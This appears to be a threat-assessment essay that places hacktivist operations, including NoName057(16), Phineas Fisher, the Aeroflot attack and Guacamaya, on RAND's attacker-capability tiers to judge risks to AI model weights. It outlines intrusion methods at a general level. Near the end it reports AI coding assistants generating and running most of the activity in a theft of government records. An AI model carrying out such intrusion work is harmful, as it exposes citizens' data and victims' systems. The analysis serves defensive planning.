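Some criminal groups, such as Qilin, supply ransomware and infrastructure to outside "affiliates", who carry out the intrusions. An attack on Israel's Shamir Medical Center in October 2025 appeared under the Qilin brand, but Israeli assessments later pointed to Iranian actors, and Check Point Research thinks they were likely Qilin affiliates. If an affiliate pays Qilin with a share of the ransom, its upfront budget hardly reflects what it receives, so the assessor should count Qilin's servers and software as the operation's infrastructure. These may meet the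 OC3 standard for infrastructure, but they don't count toward the ten experienced professionals OC3 also calls for.

Purchased access is harder to classify. RAND's outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start without access to the target. If a group buys a working password after the operation begins, the cost counts toward its budget and the tier needn't change. But the password may let the group skip the hardest part of the break-in, so the assessment should mention it separately. Otherwise a developer might expect an OC2 attacker to fail at the login when it already has a working password.

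Shared tools can also make two groups look more closely connected than they are. MuddyWater, another actor linked to MOIS, used malware signed with certificates, which are meant to show where a program came from. The names on them matched those on certificates used to sign CastleLoader, a criminal product. Check Point Research concluded that both might have got their certificates from the same source, and that MuddyWater was not necessarily a CastleLoader customer. A shared tool or certificate is therefore no reason to count another group's people or money.

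### Insiders

RAND puts an insider's attempt in OC3 regardless of the person's hacking skill. Its example is a senior member of the developer's research team. An ideologically motivated employee therefore ranks above most outside hacktivist groups, which would have to break in to get the access the employee already has. This seems right for model weights, because the leaks RAND counted apparently came from people with legitimate access.

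The definition assumes significant access to sensitive resources, so employment alone isn't enough. A recruiter who has never been allowed into the systems that hold the weights is closer to an outsider with useful knowledge of the building and staff.

The OC3 label also doesn't describe the employee's other abilities. RAND's estimates for each attack method reflect whichever attacker in the tier is best at it, so an estimate for finding zero-days is based on skilled hackers, not a disgruntled researcher. Nevo and colleagues say the measures needed against the two only partly overlap, so defences against the hackers may not stop the researcher.

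#### Acting alone or with a group

An employee acting alone is rated OC3, based on that person's access, skills and time. If a hacktivist group recruits the employee, the assessor counts what both the group and the employee contribute. Two volunteers who would be OC1 by themselves become part of an OC3 operation once a researcher with access to the weights agrees to help them. The operation is still well short of OC4, because one recruit doesn't add 100 experienced people or the resources of a state.

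The partnership could still be more dangerous than either side alone, because the group might know how to move terabytes of data unnoticed even if the employee doesn't. Both cases are OC3, so the description should include what each side contributes.

An employee whose password the group steals by deception is a victim, not an insider. The attackers remain outsiders who have obtained a credential.

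Assessors should also avoid counting insiders a group has not yet recruited. RAND treats bribery as an attack method and rates its chance of success as low for OC1 and OC2. An assessor who rates a small group as OC3 because it might bribe an employee, and then uses the much higher OC3 odds of successful bribery, has assumed the result they were trying to estimate.

An employee may not know who is recruiting them. Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026) finds that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) has used the Handala brand to solicit physical, cyber and influence operations against the United States and Israel. Someone who answered such an appeal might believe they were helping activists, but the operation would still be the ministry's, so the ministry's contribution would count.

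### One persona, three ratings

Handala is a good example because there is some basis for calling it independent, criminal-assisted or state-run. It claims to be a hacktivist group, it has used criminal malware, and the US government says MOIS controls it. Suppose it tried to steal an AI developer's weights. The figures below are invented because public sources don't give the headcount or budget of its operations.

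| Assumption | What the assessor counts | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One capable person for six weeks, with personal servers | 1.4 person-months, $8,000 | OC2 |
| Criminal-assisted | The same person, purchased malware and four hired intruders for two months | 9.4 person-months, $48,000 | OC3, near the bottom |
| State-run | 30 intelligence staff for six months, with intercepted communications and legal cover | 180 person-months, $2 million | OC4, near the bottom |

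The criminal-assisted version has nearly five times the money and nearly seven times the labour of the OC2 benchmark. Treating the benchmarks as ceilings puts it in OC3, although it has only 16% of the OC3 labour and 5% of the money. If the group had bought a $2,000 tool and hired nobody, it would have stayed in OC2.

The state-run version has three times the labour and twice the money of OC3, plus resources that private groups can't normally get. But if the ministry had assigned one officer for six weeks with $8,000 and no other help, the operation would have been OC2. Knowing that a state sponsors the persona raises only the estimate of what it could do next time.

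### When the attribution may be wrong

These ratings depend on attribution, which can be badly wrong. Anyone who believed the early suspicions that a Russian agency was behind Anonymous Sudan, and counted that agency's resources, would have overrated the two brothers who ran it by several tiers. The Shamir Medical Center attackers would have been underrated, because early descriptions treated the attack as ordinary ransomware. A critic could reasonably say that a method this sensitive to an uncertain fact isn't much use.

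An assessor doesn't have to settle on a single attribution, though. On the figures above, Handala's rating would be "OC2 if independent, OC4 if MOIS runs it, with the second much more likely". A developer whose defences already stop OC3 operations can then disregard the first two rows of the table and concentrate on how confident it is in the third.

The critic is right that anyone can imagine a government behind any persona, and that ranges which all run up to OC4 won't help a developer choose its defences. A range should extend to OC4 only where there is positive evidence of a sponsor, such as payments, shared infrastructure or identified staff. Attacking a government's enemies isn't enough, because genuine volunteers do that too.

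## Placing groups that mainly disrupt services

In most hacktivist attacks, the attackers either flood a website with traffic or change the settings on an industrial control panel left open to the internet. Police and security agencies have published enough about both kinds of attack to rate them on RAND's scale, and both rank near the bottom.

### How much of hacktivism is flooding

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) surveys the incidents that affect the EU each year. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) covers the twelve months to June 2025. The latest edition (ENISA, 2026) covers calendar year 2025 and draws on 8,257 incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026).

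| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| Hacktivist (2025) or ideology-driven (2026) | 79% | 57.3% |
| Denial of service | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Intrusions (2025) or unauthorised access (2026) | 17.8% | 39.5% |

Hacktivist incidents rose from about 3,850 to about 4,730, even though their share of the total fell from 79% to 57.3%. The share fell because ENISA recorded far more break-ins, up from roughly 870 to 3,260. The two editions use different labels and overlap by six months, so they are a poor basis for judging a trend.

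In Boutemeur and colleagues' breakdown of the hacktivist incidents alone, denial of service made up 91.5%, claimed intrusions 5.1% and data breaches 3.4%. That is roughly 200 claimed intrusions and 130 data breaches in a year, spread over at least 88 groups. These few cases matter more to an AI developer than the thousands of denial-of-service attacks.

ENISA's percentages probably exaggerate hacktivists' share of the overall threat. The agency relies mainly on open sources, and hacktivists announce their attacks, while Boutemeur and colleagues note that espionage campaigns typically take between six months and more than four years to become public. For the same year, the *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, instead lists espionage and prepositioning (getting into a system early for later use) as the leading motive, at 38% of recorded activity.

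#### How often the floods work

ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* reports that only 2% of the hacktivist incidents in the 2025 edition, fewer than 80, disrupted a service. Boutemeur and colleagues looked at the five most active groups and found that about 1.5% of attacks by Keymous+ and Mr Hamza slowed or interrupted a website, a slightly higher rate than for the other three. NoName057(16), the most prolific of the five, caused almost no confirmed outages.

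ENISA found that ideology-driven incidents in calendar year 2025 had no significant or large-scale impact, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*. Representatives of organisations in critical sectors told the agency that denial-of-service attacks were "background noise".

The true rate of disruption may be somewhat higher than 2%, since a company has little reason to confirm that its website was down for ten minutes. But even if the rate were 10%, 90% of floods would cause no noticeable disruption. By this standard, Anonymous Sudan, which disrupted ChatGPT, was unusually effective.

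### NoName057(16) and its 4,000 supporters

NoName057(16) has been active since 2022. Boutemeur and colleagues attribute 63.1% of claimed attacks to it. That is probably its share of attacks claimed by the top five groups only, because the percentages for those five add up to exactly 100, leaving nothing for the other 83 or more groups.

On 15 July 2025, police forces shut down the group's botnet (a network of machines it controlled), which used hundreds of computer systems, according to Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025). The shutdown was part of Operation Eastwood, which the EU's police agency, Europol, helped coordinate. The authorities also issued seven arrest warrants. Help Net Security's *Global crackdown hits pro-Russian cybercrime, 100+ systems taken down worldwide* lists two arrests and 24 house searches.

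Europol put NoName057(16)'s following at about 4,000. The organisers recruited on pro-Russian channels and forums, and volunteers brought in friends from gaming or hacking forums, according to The Sofia Globe's *Global operation targets pro-Russian cybercrime network NoName057(16)* (2025). A platform called DDoSia simplified the technical work so that new recruits could join attacks quickly. The group paid participants in cryptocurrency and rewarded them with leader boards, badges and public praise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*.

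#### Why a following isn't a staff

RAND's benchmark for OC5, the highest tier, is 1,000 people. Entering 4,000 under "people" for NoName057(16) would misleadingly give the group four times the workforce of a superpower's top-priority operation.

The 1,000 people in RAND's description are experts, whereas Help Net Security describes NoName057(16)'s supporters as lacking advanced technical expertise and relying on automated tools. A DDoSia volunteer contributes mostly an internet connection, so it makes more sense to count the volunteers as infrastructure, alongside the group's own servers, than as personnel.

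Far fewer people organise the attacks. During Eastwood the authorities sent legal warnings to more than 1,000 supporters, 15 of them administrators, according to TechNadu's *NoName057(16) Dismantled*. Fifteen is a much better starting point than 4,000 for estimating the size of the core, though it can't be treated as a full count because police may not have identified everyone and may not have sent warnings to those facing arrest.

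A large following could help a group steal a model, because 4,000 sympathisers might include a skilled intruder or even someone who works for an AI company. But such people don't count towards the group's capability until it recruits them. Boutemeur and colleagues describe NoName057(16) and another group, OverFlame, as members of the Z-Pentest Alliance, but membership doesn't show that the groups share staff.

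Eurojust announced that the operation had taken the group down, but *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes the success as "likely to be temporary". Five months later, US agencies and their allies still named NoName057(16) in a warning about attacks on industrial equipment. The group is resilient, but rebuilding a botnet takes quite different skills from keeping a hidden foothold in someone else's network.

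### Break-ins at industrial sites

The NSA and FBI issued that warning on 9 December 2025 in a joint advisory with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and more than 20 other organisations (NSA, 2025). The advisory names four groups: Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, Z-Pentest, NoName057(16) and Sector16.

These groups got in through virtual network computing (VNC), software that lets engineers see and operate a computer's screen from elsewhere to look after equipment. If they leave the connection open to the internet with little protection, a stranger can find it and operate the same controls. Moore (2025) reports in *Russian ‘hacktivists’ damage critical infrastructure operating tech* that the victims included water, food and energy sites.

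CISA's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure* describes the attacks as "less sophisticated" and "lower-impact" than those of advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled intruders, often working for a government, who stay in a network for a long time. This comparison alone doesn't settle the tier, since a ten-person criminal gang at OC3 would also be less sophisticated than an intelligence service. The attack method is better evidence, because a single amateur could use an exposed VNC connection after finding it and perhaps guessing a weak password.

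In some attacks, the groups simultaneously flooded a network with traffic to help them break into the system that operators use to monitor and control the plant, according to HSToday's *Joint advisory flags pro-Russia hacktivist threats to critical infrastructure*. Coordinating a flood with a break-in took more organisation than the other attacks, so OC2 fits these cases better.

#### Videos and boasts

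Z-Pentest Alliance publishes videos of its members tampering with industrial systems in several European countries. Boutemeur and colleagues report that these attacks had no significant operational effect, and they think the group shares the footage to amplify the threat for psychological impact. A video can show that somebody reached a control screen, but not that the equipment responded or that the screen belonged to the plant named in the caption.

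The group has also claimed to be associated with Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to the Russian state. Boutemeur and colleagues couldn't verify this and consider it doubtful. An assessor who accepted the claim would be scoring the group as if it had a state's resources, based only on the group's own statement.

Even ENISA's incident counts include attacks that hacktivists claimed, so they partly reflect what the groups want people to believe they are doing. To rate capability, an assessor needs evidence the group doesn't control, such as confirmation from the victim, a forensic investigation or stolen data that the owner recognises. Some real intrusions will go unconfirmed because the victim stays silent, so a rating based on confirmed attacks is a minimum estimate of the group's capability.

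### The scoring sheet

The sheet below rates a NoName057(16) flood against one website and a break-in through an exposed VNC connection. Several entries are estimates because nobody has published the hours or money spent on individual attacks.

| Factor | Flood by NoName057(16) | Break-in through exposed VNC |
|---|---|---|
| People | A share of the time of about 15 administrators | Unpublished, but one is enough |
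| Skill | Low for volunteers, higher for the tool's builders | Basic |
| Time | About 1.5 working days per incident (estimate) | Hours or days (estimate) |
| Money | About $30 in server costs per incident (estimate) | Under $1,000 (estimate) |
| Infrastructure | Several hundred servers, plus volunteers' machines | An ordinary computer |
| Persistence | None, as the attackers never enter | None needed |
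| Flaws used | None needed | Poor security settings |
| Tier | OC2, lower part | OC1 |

The time estimate for the floods starts from the 2025 edition of ENISA's survey. If NoName057(16) was responsible for 63.1% of the hacktivist incidents, it carried out about 2,430 in a year, or nearly seven a day. Fifteen administrators working 240 days each would put in 3,600 working days, or about 1.5 days per incident. The real number of incidents was probably lower, for the reason given above, and half as many would mean about three days per incident. Counting attacks outside the EU would lower the time per incident again.

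The OC2 benchmark is one person working for about six weeks, or about 28 working days. The average flood would have required that much work only if the 15 administrators had carried out fewer than 130 attacks in the year.

The cost estimate assumes 300 rented servers at $20 a month each, or $6,000 a month for about 200 incidents, which is about $30 per incident. It leaves out cryptocurrency payments to volunteers, which are of unknown size. Even if these payments were several times the server bill, each incident would still cost far less than the $10,000 that OC2 allows.

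#### A longer campaign

Some of the group's operations were larger than average. Boutemeur and colleagues report that it attacked Belgian electoral infrastructure for seven consecutive days in retaliation for Belgium's promise of military equipment to Ukraine. These attacks would probably count as one operation under the rule that Peled and colleagues use for satellite incidents.

If all 15 administrators had worked on nothing else that week, they would have put in 105 person-days, nearly four times the OC2 benchmark. But the group was running continuous campaigns across Europe, so they can't have spent all their time on Belgium. A quarter of their time would be 26 person-days, just within the benchmark. Even that is probably too high, because the software sends the traffic and the administrators mainly choose targets and keep the servers running.

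#### The servers

Infrastructure is the only factor that doesn't fit OC2. Several hundred servers are more than that tier's "personal infrastructure" and closer to OC3's "major attack infrastructure". Someone who treats every benchmark as a strict ceiling could put the floods in OC3 for this reason alone.

Raising the rating to OC3 because of the botnet would be misleading in an assessment of weight theft. An OC3 operation also has ten experienced professionals working for several months, and nothing published about these floods suggests that kind of effort. The botnet's servers have the known purpose of adding to the volume of attack traffic. An intruder could use some of them to hide where a connection comes from, but would still need to find a way in. It is better to keep the rating at OC2 and mention the botnet separately.

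A Russian state organisation allegedly had a role in building the group's tool. That allegation doesn't change this rating either, but it does change the separate estimate of what the group could do next.

#### Smaller groups

Many disruptive groups are far less organised than NoName057(16), and OC1 fits them well. Some appear after a political event, claim a few attacks and vanish. INDOHAXSEC Team attacked Belgian targets from 10 to 12 December 2024, and a group calling itself Fredens of Security attacked four countries between 12 and 15 December. Anonymous VNLBN lasted longer, claiming at least 27 attacks on France in April and May 2025. Boutemeur and colleagues found no activity by these groups outside those short campaigns. One person with a rented attack tool could do as much in several days for under $1,000.

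#### Groups that may belong higher

A minority of hacktivist groups have moved beyond floods and exposed control panels. Boutemeur and colleagues list several that launched their own ransomware services, including CyberVolk and KillSecurity. Someone has to break into a victim's network before ransomware can work, so a group that carries out these attacks itself has skills that a flood doesn't require, though a group that only rents the software to others may lack them.

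Infrastructure Destruction Squad, which appeared in June 2025, reportedly developed VoltRuptor, malicious software for industrial systems. It was on sale on the dark web, with advertised features including advanced persistence and ways to frustrate forensic investigators. If the software does what its sellers claim, its developers are well above OC1. Boutemeur and colleagues thought it too early to assess this, and saw a realistic possibility that a Russian state-linked group was using the name. The advertisement is only a claim until someone independent analyses the software or confirms an attack that used it.

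### Does physical damage show high capability?

Hacktivists who can interfere with a town's water supply are still placed in the lowest tier. Moore reports damage to the technology that runs critical infrastructure, and few criminal gangs do anything so dangerous. These hacktivists would score much higher if capability meant the ability to cause harm.

However, RAND's tiers measure what an attacker puts into an operation, while the harm depends heavily on what the victim has connected to the internet. An exposed VNC connection is just as easy to use whether it controls a garden sprinkler or a water treatment plant. The consequences are a good reason for the plant to protect the connection, but an AI developer can't infer from them whether the same people could get past a defence.

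The attackers can also choose from a very large number of sites. If 1% of industrial sites have left a control panel open, a group that tries 500 sites has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one open panel. Only a few companies hold frontier model weights, and a group that tried five of them with the same 1% chance at each would succeed about 5% of the time. Even 5% is too high, because an open panel at a water plant gives direct access to the controls, while an open system at an AI company usually wouldn't hold the weights.

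The objection is partly right, because some physical attacks are difficult. An intruder may have to understand an industrial process well enough to cause a chosen kind of damage while the operators' screens look normal. But someone who changes settings at random on an open control panel may also break a pump, and a news report could describe both attacks in the same words. To tell them apart, an assessor would need to know how well the site was protected and whether the attackers got the effect they intended. Damage at a plant that had closed off its remote access would be much stronger evidence of skill than anything in the December advisory's account of exposed VNC connections.

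## Placing groups that carry out long intrusions

A few hacktivists have moved through a victim's systems and stolen a lot of data, as in Phineas Fisher's break-in at Hacking Team, the attack on Aeroflot and Guacamaya's thefts of military email. These are probably the most advanced hacktivist intrusions on public record.

### Phineas Fisher

Phineas Fisher is the pseudonym of a hacker who identifies as female and, as far as anyone knows, works alone. In 2014 she broke into Gamma Group, which sells surveillance software to governments, and leaked its client list and source code. A year later she did much the same to another surveillance company, Hacking Team. In 2016 she leaked the personal details of about 5,000 Catalan police officers from their union's website and stole a large sum from a bank on the Isle of Man. The Italian investigation into the Hacking Team break-in closed without identifying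 her.

Fisher published accounts of how she carried out these attacks. Maynard and McLaughlin (2020) used these accounts in *Big Fish, Little Fish, Critical Infrastructure* to map the four intrusions onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. In all four, Fisher got in by attacking software exposed to the internet, usually a web application.

Once inside, she kept a second access route in case defenders found the first, and she mostly ran her tools in memory, where they leave fewer traces than on disk. To get passwords, she watched what the victim's administrators typed, and at Hacking Team she also intercepted two-factor logins. Maynard and McLaughlin compare these methods with those of state actors. She used a simpler method to get the data out, ordinary file transfers, which look like normal traffic. Maynard and McLaughlin point out that companies often don't monitor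 the extra bandwidth.

#### A zero-day that may not have been necessary

The Hacking Team intrusion was the most demanding of the four. Fisher reverse-engineered the software of the company's VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to the internal network from outside, and found a zero-day in it. She then wrote a modified version of the appliance's firmware, its built-in software, with a backdoor and the tools she needed for the next steps.

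The same appliance later turned out to be vulnerable to Shellshock too, a widely known flaw that takes very little skill to exploit, so Fisher may not have needed the zero-day. The zero-day still counts towards her capability, because she found it herself and it could have worked on a fully patched appliance. But Hacking Team had left such an easy way into its network that the rest of the intrusion is poor evidence of how she would have done against careful defenders.

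#### One very good hacker is still one person

Maynard and McLaughlin give no hours or costs, but the dates set a rough upper limit. If Fisher started on Hacking Team after finishing with Gamma Group about a year earlier, she can't have spent more than 12 person-months on it, even if she did nothing else all year. That is a fifth of the 60 person-months in the OC3 benchmark.

Her skill is harder to place. Maynard and McLaughlin conclude that the skills needed for a successful intrusion are "readily attainable". This seems fair for the attacks on web applications, and her own video of the police union attack showed simple flaws. It fits the Hacking Team intrusion less well, because she found a new flaw in a network appliance and rewrote its firmware, which most people who can break into a badly written website can't do. That intrusion meets OC3 on skill but is much closer to OC2 on people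 and labour. The other three intrusions fit OC2, though the police union attack might only be OC1.

One exceptional hacker may well be "comparable to" ten ordinary professionals at finding a single flaw, which is an argument for placing the Hacking Team intrusion in OC3 outright. The argument is less convincing for the work after the break-in, which the intruder still had to do alone.

A lack of money apparently didn't hold Fisher back. In November 2019 she offered up to $100,000 for each leak from targets such as oil, mining and surveillance companies. The maximum payment is ten times the OC2 budget. Hackers would be paid only if they succeeded, so the offer wouldn't fund an intrusion in advance, but it might persuade skilled people to try.

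### Aeroflot

On 28 July 2025 the computer systems of Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, went down. The company cancelled 108 flights that day, according to Meduza's *Assessing Aeroflot's aftermath* (2025). Two groups, the Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, claimed the attack. The Cyber Partisans are Belarusian hacktivists who emerged during the protests against Alexander Lukashenko's contested re-election in 2020. Silent Crow is pro-Ukrainian, and its members are unknown. Russian journalists had earlier suggested that the name might be a cover for a better-known group, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Aeroflot causing mass flight disruptions, Russia says*.

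The Bell, an independent Russian outlet, published the most detailed account of the break-in, based on anonymous sources close to the airline and the investigation. Its findings differ from the hackers' own account in several places. Meduza's *How Ukrainian and Belarusian hackers wreaked havoc on Russia's flagship airline* (2025) and The Record's *Russia's flagship airline hacked through little-known tech vendor, according to new report* both summarise the findings, though The Record warns that it could not verify them.

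| | The hackers' claim | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside | About a year | Contractor's defenders removed them after a January 2025 detection; they returned in May (The Bell) |
| Way in | The director's password, unchanged since 2022 | A contractor's remote access, and no two-factor login on some servers (The Bell) |
| Data taken | 22 terabytes | "No confirmation" of any leak (Russia's media regulator) |
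| Destruction | 7,000 servers | An order to wipe about 10,000 workstations (The Bell) |
| Recovery | Weeks or months | 24 hours (an unnamed Aeroflot source), or months of manual work (The Bell) |

#### What is confirmed

Russian authorities confirmed a cyberattack, which they rarely do, and prosecutors opened a criminal case over unauthorised access, but Aeroflot blamed a technical failure. Thousands of passengers experienced the outage, so it is not in dispute.

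There is less evidence for the theft, at least on the scale the hackers claimed. According to The Moscow Times' *Hackers Claim to Publish Aeroflot CEO's Flight History After Cyberattack* (2025), they answered the regulator's denial by posting what appeared to be the chief executive's flight history. They also published internal documents, audio recordings and pilots' medical records. The Bell found a document about military transport, signed by a Defence Ministry representative, among the stolen files. So the hackers almost certainly took something. But Meduza puts the main body of published data at a little over three gigabytes, about 1/7,000 of the 22 terabytes they claimed, and nobody outside the two groups has confirmed that total. They may have held most of the data back to protect passengers, since their spokesperson said that only people with military, intelligence or classified work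 had reason to worry.

The claims about destruction are equally hard to check. The Bell's figure is for workstations the attackers tried to wipe, and the hackers' is for servers they say they destroyed, so neither can be used to confirm the other. The Bell did find that airport check-in computers stopped working once they lost contact with the main corporate domain, the central system that controls who can log in to which machine.

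#### The claimed year

If Silent Crow's claim is true, it entered Aeroflot's network around July 2024. According to The Bell, the first network the hackers are known to have entered belonged to Bakka Soft, a small software developer that worked on the airline's apps. Defenders found and removed them there in January 2025. They came back in May, and by midsummer they had lasting access to Aeroflot's own network.

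On that account, the final unbroken stay lasted three months at most. Both accounts could still be partly right, since the intruders may have been in Bakka Soft's systems well before January, or kept a foothold elsewhere that nobody noticed. The chief executive's flight history doesn't settle how long they had access. The records began in April 2024, but a copy of the database made later would still include those old entries. They ended in June 2025, which suggests only that the hackers still had access then or later.

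The exact date matters little for the tier because preparation and failed attempts also count. Even if the hackers began only in January 2025, they spent about six months on this target, which is enough for OC3.

Their persistence is less impressive than a year of hidden access would be. Defenders caught them once, and they got back in largely because nobody fixed the problem. Meduza reports that Bakka Soft took no further security measures after January, and The Record reports that Aeroflot didn't significantly tighten security for its contractors. Still, returning to the same target after being evicted takes a commitment that the groups behind most denial-of-service attacks have never shown.

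#### Tools and skill

A few weeks before the Aeroflot attack, the Russian security company Kaspersky published an analysis of malware that it thought the Cyber Partisans had probably used elsewhere. *TTPs of Cyber Partisans activity aimed at espionage and disruption* (2025), from Kaspersky ICS CERT, describes two programs the group developed. Vasilek is a backdoor that receives commands through a Telegram group chat and runs only on machines its makers choose, to avoid detection elsewhere. Pryanik is a wiper, a program that destroys data, and it activates at a preset date and time. It disables security software by exploiting a known flaw in another company's security product.

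The programmers who wrote these tools are capable but make mistakes. Vasilek contains several commands that do nothing, apparently because nobody finished writing them. In one intrusion the attackers left traces that allowed Kaspersky's analysts to decode their tools, and in another they either forgot to encrypt their traffic or chose not to.

Most of the other tools were free, publicly available programs that the attackers hadn't modified. The Aeroflot intruders' use of about two dozen malware tools therefore doesn't imply a large team, because one person can download that many in an afternoon.

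The Bell's account doesn't mention any zero-days at Aeroflot, and the airline's own weaknesses seem to have been enough to let the attackers in. The Cyber Partisans say it was still running Windows XP, and The Bell found that two departments with separate budgets and contractors shared responsibility for security. Aeroflot spent $10.8 million on cybersecurity in 2024, slightly more than the whole budget of an OC4 operation.

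#### The tier

Neither group has published its headcount. To reach the OC3 benchmark of 60 person-months, they would have needed an average of five people working full time for the claimed year, or 20 for the three months after May. Twenty seems unlikely, but five seems plausible for two established groups working together, although many of their members may have been volunteers with other jobs.

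Their spending is also unknown, but $100,000 would be a generous estimate, and that is a tenth of the OC3 maximum. They used free tools and a free messaging service as the control channel, and their members probably weren't paid.

The attack fits best in the lower part of OC3, well beyond OC2. It meets the OC3 level for duration and probably for skill, but it may fall short on staff and almost certainly falls short on money.

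A government could have contributed to the attack on Aeroflot, which would raise the rating. Ukraine's military intelligence agency has claimed attacks on Russia's civil aviation authority and the aircraft maker Tupolev. But it claimed those in its own name, and there is no public evidence that it supplied people or money for the Aeroflot attack.

### Guacamaya

Guacamaya, a Latin American group with environmental and anti-military aims, stole far more confirmed data with much less effort per victim. In September 2022 it released "Repressive Forces", a collection made up mostly of email from armed forces and police in Chile, Mexico, Peru, Colombia and El Salvador. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, puts the collection at around 10 terabytes of email. CyberScoop's *The politics and power of Latin American hacktivists Guacamaya* reports more than 13 terabytes for the whole collection,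 and between 20 and 25 for everything the group released from March 2022 onwards.

The Guacamaya hacks are better confirmed than the Aeroflot one. Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, acknowledged the attack on the army and said the leaked details about his health were true, according to The Record's *Mexican president confirms 'Guacamaya' hack targeting regional militaries*. The head of Chile's Joint Chiefs of Staff resigned over the leak there. Colombia's army said only that it was "aware of the possible extraction of information", according to Space War's *Hacking revelations put Mexico military on defensive*.

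#### Known flaws and unpatched servers

In most cases Guacamaya used ProxyShell, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft had released patches in 2021, but the victims hadn't installed them. Mexico's defence ministry used a different mail system, Zimbra, so ProxyShell can't by itself explain the break-in there. EFF says auditors had already warned the Mexican government about its weaknesses.

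The federal auditor found that the ministry had spent at least 2,518 million pesos on cybersecurity controls between 2013 and 2019, according to Infobae's *Liberaron a mando militar detenido por hackeo de Guacamaya Leaks*. As at Aeroflot, a large security budget didn't mean basic protections were in place.

The intruders could have taken this much data without a long stay. At a steady 100 megabits per second, copying the six terabytes from Mexico's defence ministry would take less than six days. A mail server also keeps its most valuable contents in one place, so the thieves didn't have to search a whole network for them. The theft shows that hacktivists can receive, store and distribute terabytes, which is roughly the size of a frontier model's weights, but developers have good reason to guard those weights more closely than these armies guarded their email.

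#### Was there an insider in Mexico?

Mexico's military authorities reportedly detained a lieutenant colonel from the defence ministry's IT department in 2023. If he had helped the hackers from inside, the Mexican operation would belong in OC3.

The public evidence for this is thin. Mexico News Daily's *Army officer detained in connection with Defense Ministry hack* notes that the government hadn't confirmed the arrest. According to the blog Borderland Beat (2023), the officer was accused of breaching military duties, specifically the "loss of military information". That would fit an officer who failed to protect the servers at least as well as one who helped the hackers. A military judge provisionally released him after six days. Without more evidence, the Mexican case should get the same rating as the others.

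#### The tier

Guacamaya's published messages seem to have several authors, and the group told CyberScoop that it was neither one person nor one people. If four members worked full time from March to September 2022, they spent 24 person-months on at least 14 organisations: seven military and police bodies, Colombia's prosecutors and six mining companies. That averages 1.7 person-months per victim, close to the 1.4 that OC2 allows. Four is a guess, but even with ten members the average would be only 4.3, far below the OC3 benchmark.

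The same method worked on several victims, so most of the later break-ins probably took less effort than the first. OC2 fits them well, and some may have been OC1.

It makes more sense to count the "Repressive Forces" intrusions separately, because each army ran its own servers and breaking into one didn't give access to the next. An AI developer would also face only one of these efforts unless the group dropped its other targets. An assessor could instead treat the intrusions as one operation, since the group released the material together for a single political purpose. That would push the rating towards OC3 on labour.

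### The three cases side by side

The sheet below uses the same factors as the one for floods and open control panels, with a row added for the victim's defences.

| Factor | Hacking Team, 2015 | Aeroflot, 2025 | Guacamaya, one victim, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | Perhaps five to ten (estimate) | A share of perhaps four (estimate) |
| Skill | High | High | Moderate |
| Time | Under a year, probably months | Six months to a year, with an interruption | Days or weeks (estimate) |
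| Money | Under $10,000 (estimate) | Under $100,000 (estimate) | A few thousand dollars, mostly storage (estimate) |
| Infrastructure | Chains of proxies, own firmware | Own malware, Telegram as control channel | Ordinary servers, terabytes of storage |
| Persistence | Strong, with a backup way in | Strong after May, but defenders had removed them once | Little needed |
| Flaws used | One zero-day, perhaps unnecessary | No zero-day reported | Known flaws, at least on Exchange servers |
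| Victim's defences | Appliance open to a well-known flaw | Costly but disorganised | Unpatched or flagged by auditors |
| Tier | Between OC2 and OC3 | OC3, lower part | OC2 |

Money is the weakest entry in every column. Only the Aeroflot attack probably cost more than the OC2 limit of $10,000, and nothing suggests that any of these attackers spent close to $1 million.

In a more recent intrusion, between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group stole millions of citizens' records from nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes how the attackers relied on Claude Code and GPT-4.1. They used more than 400 custom scripts, which would suggest a sizeable team if people had written them all, but researchers at Gambit Security found that Claude had generated and run about 75% of the remote activity. The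 group may not have been politically motivated, so the case doesn't justify rating hacktivists as more capable. It is, however, a good reason not to infer a group's size from the amount of code it leaves behind.

### Which intrusions become public

These ratings depend partly on the attackers' own accounts, and their motives differ. Silent Crow wanted to show that it had dealt Aeroflot a strategic blow, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Fisher wanted to inspire other hackers, so she had a reason to make break-ins look easy. Guacamaya told CyberScoop that "Anyone can do what we have done." An assessor who took such claims of ease at face value would underrate the people who made them.

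Hackers may also hide how they got in. The Cyber Partisans have described exploiting software flaws and recruiting employees to let them in, but Kaspersky ICS CERT found that they had used phishing emails. It suggested that the group's descriptions might be meant to confuse. Kaspersky isn't neutral either, since it is based in Moscow and was one of Aeroflot's main security contractors. The hackers also claim that many of their victims used its products, according to The Record's *Belarusian hackers taunt Kaspersky over report detailing their attacks*. Where the two disagree, the malware samples are better evidence than what either side says.

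Failed intrusions rarely become public, so it is impossible to work out a success rate. If Fisher tried forty companies and got into four, her published guides would look the same as if she had tried only those four. The January eviction from Bakka Soft's network is an exception, known only because the hackers returned and grounded an airline.

The victims also had basic security weaknesses. Hacking Team's appliance had a well-known flaw, Aeroflot lacked two-factor login on some servers, and several Latin American armies had left their mail servers unpatched for months. Hacktivists may choose weak targets, or they may try all sorts and succeed only against the weak ones. Either way, these intrusions don't show whether the same people could breach a strong defence. An intruder who can get in through a contractor's account has no need to reveal a zero-day, so a group may have skills that it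 didn't need to use against these victims.

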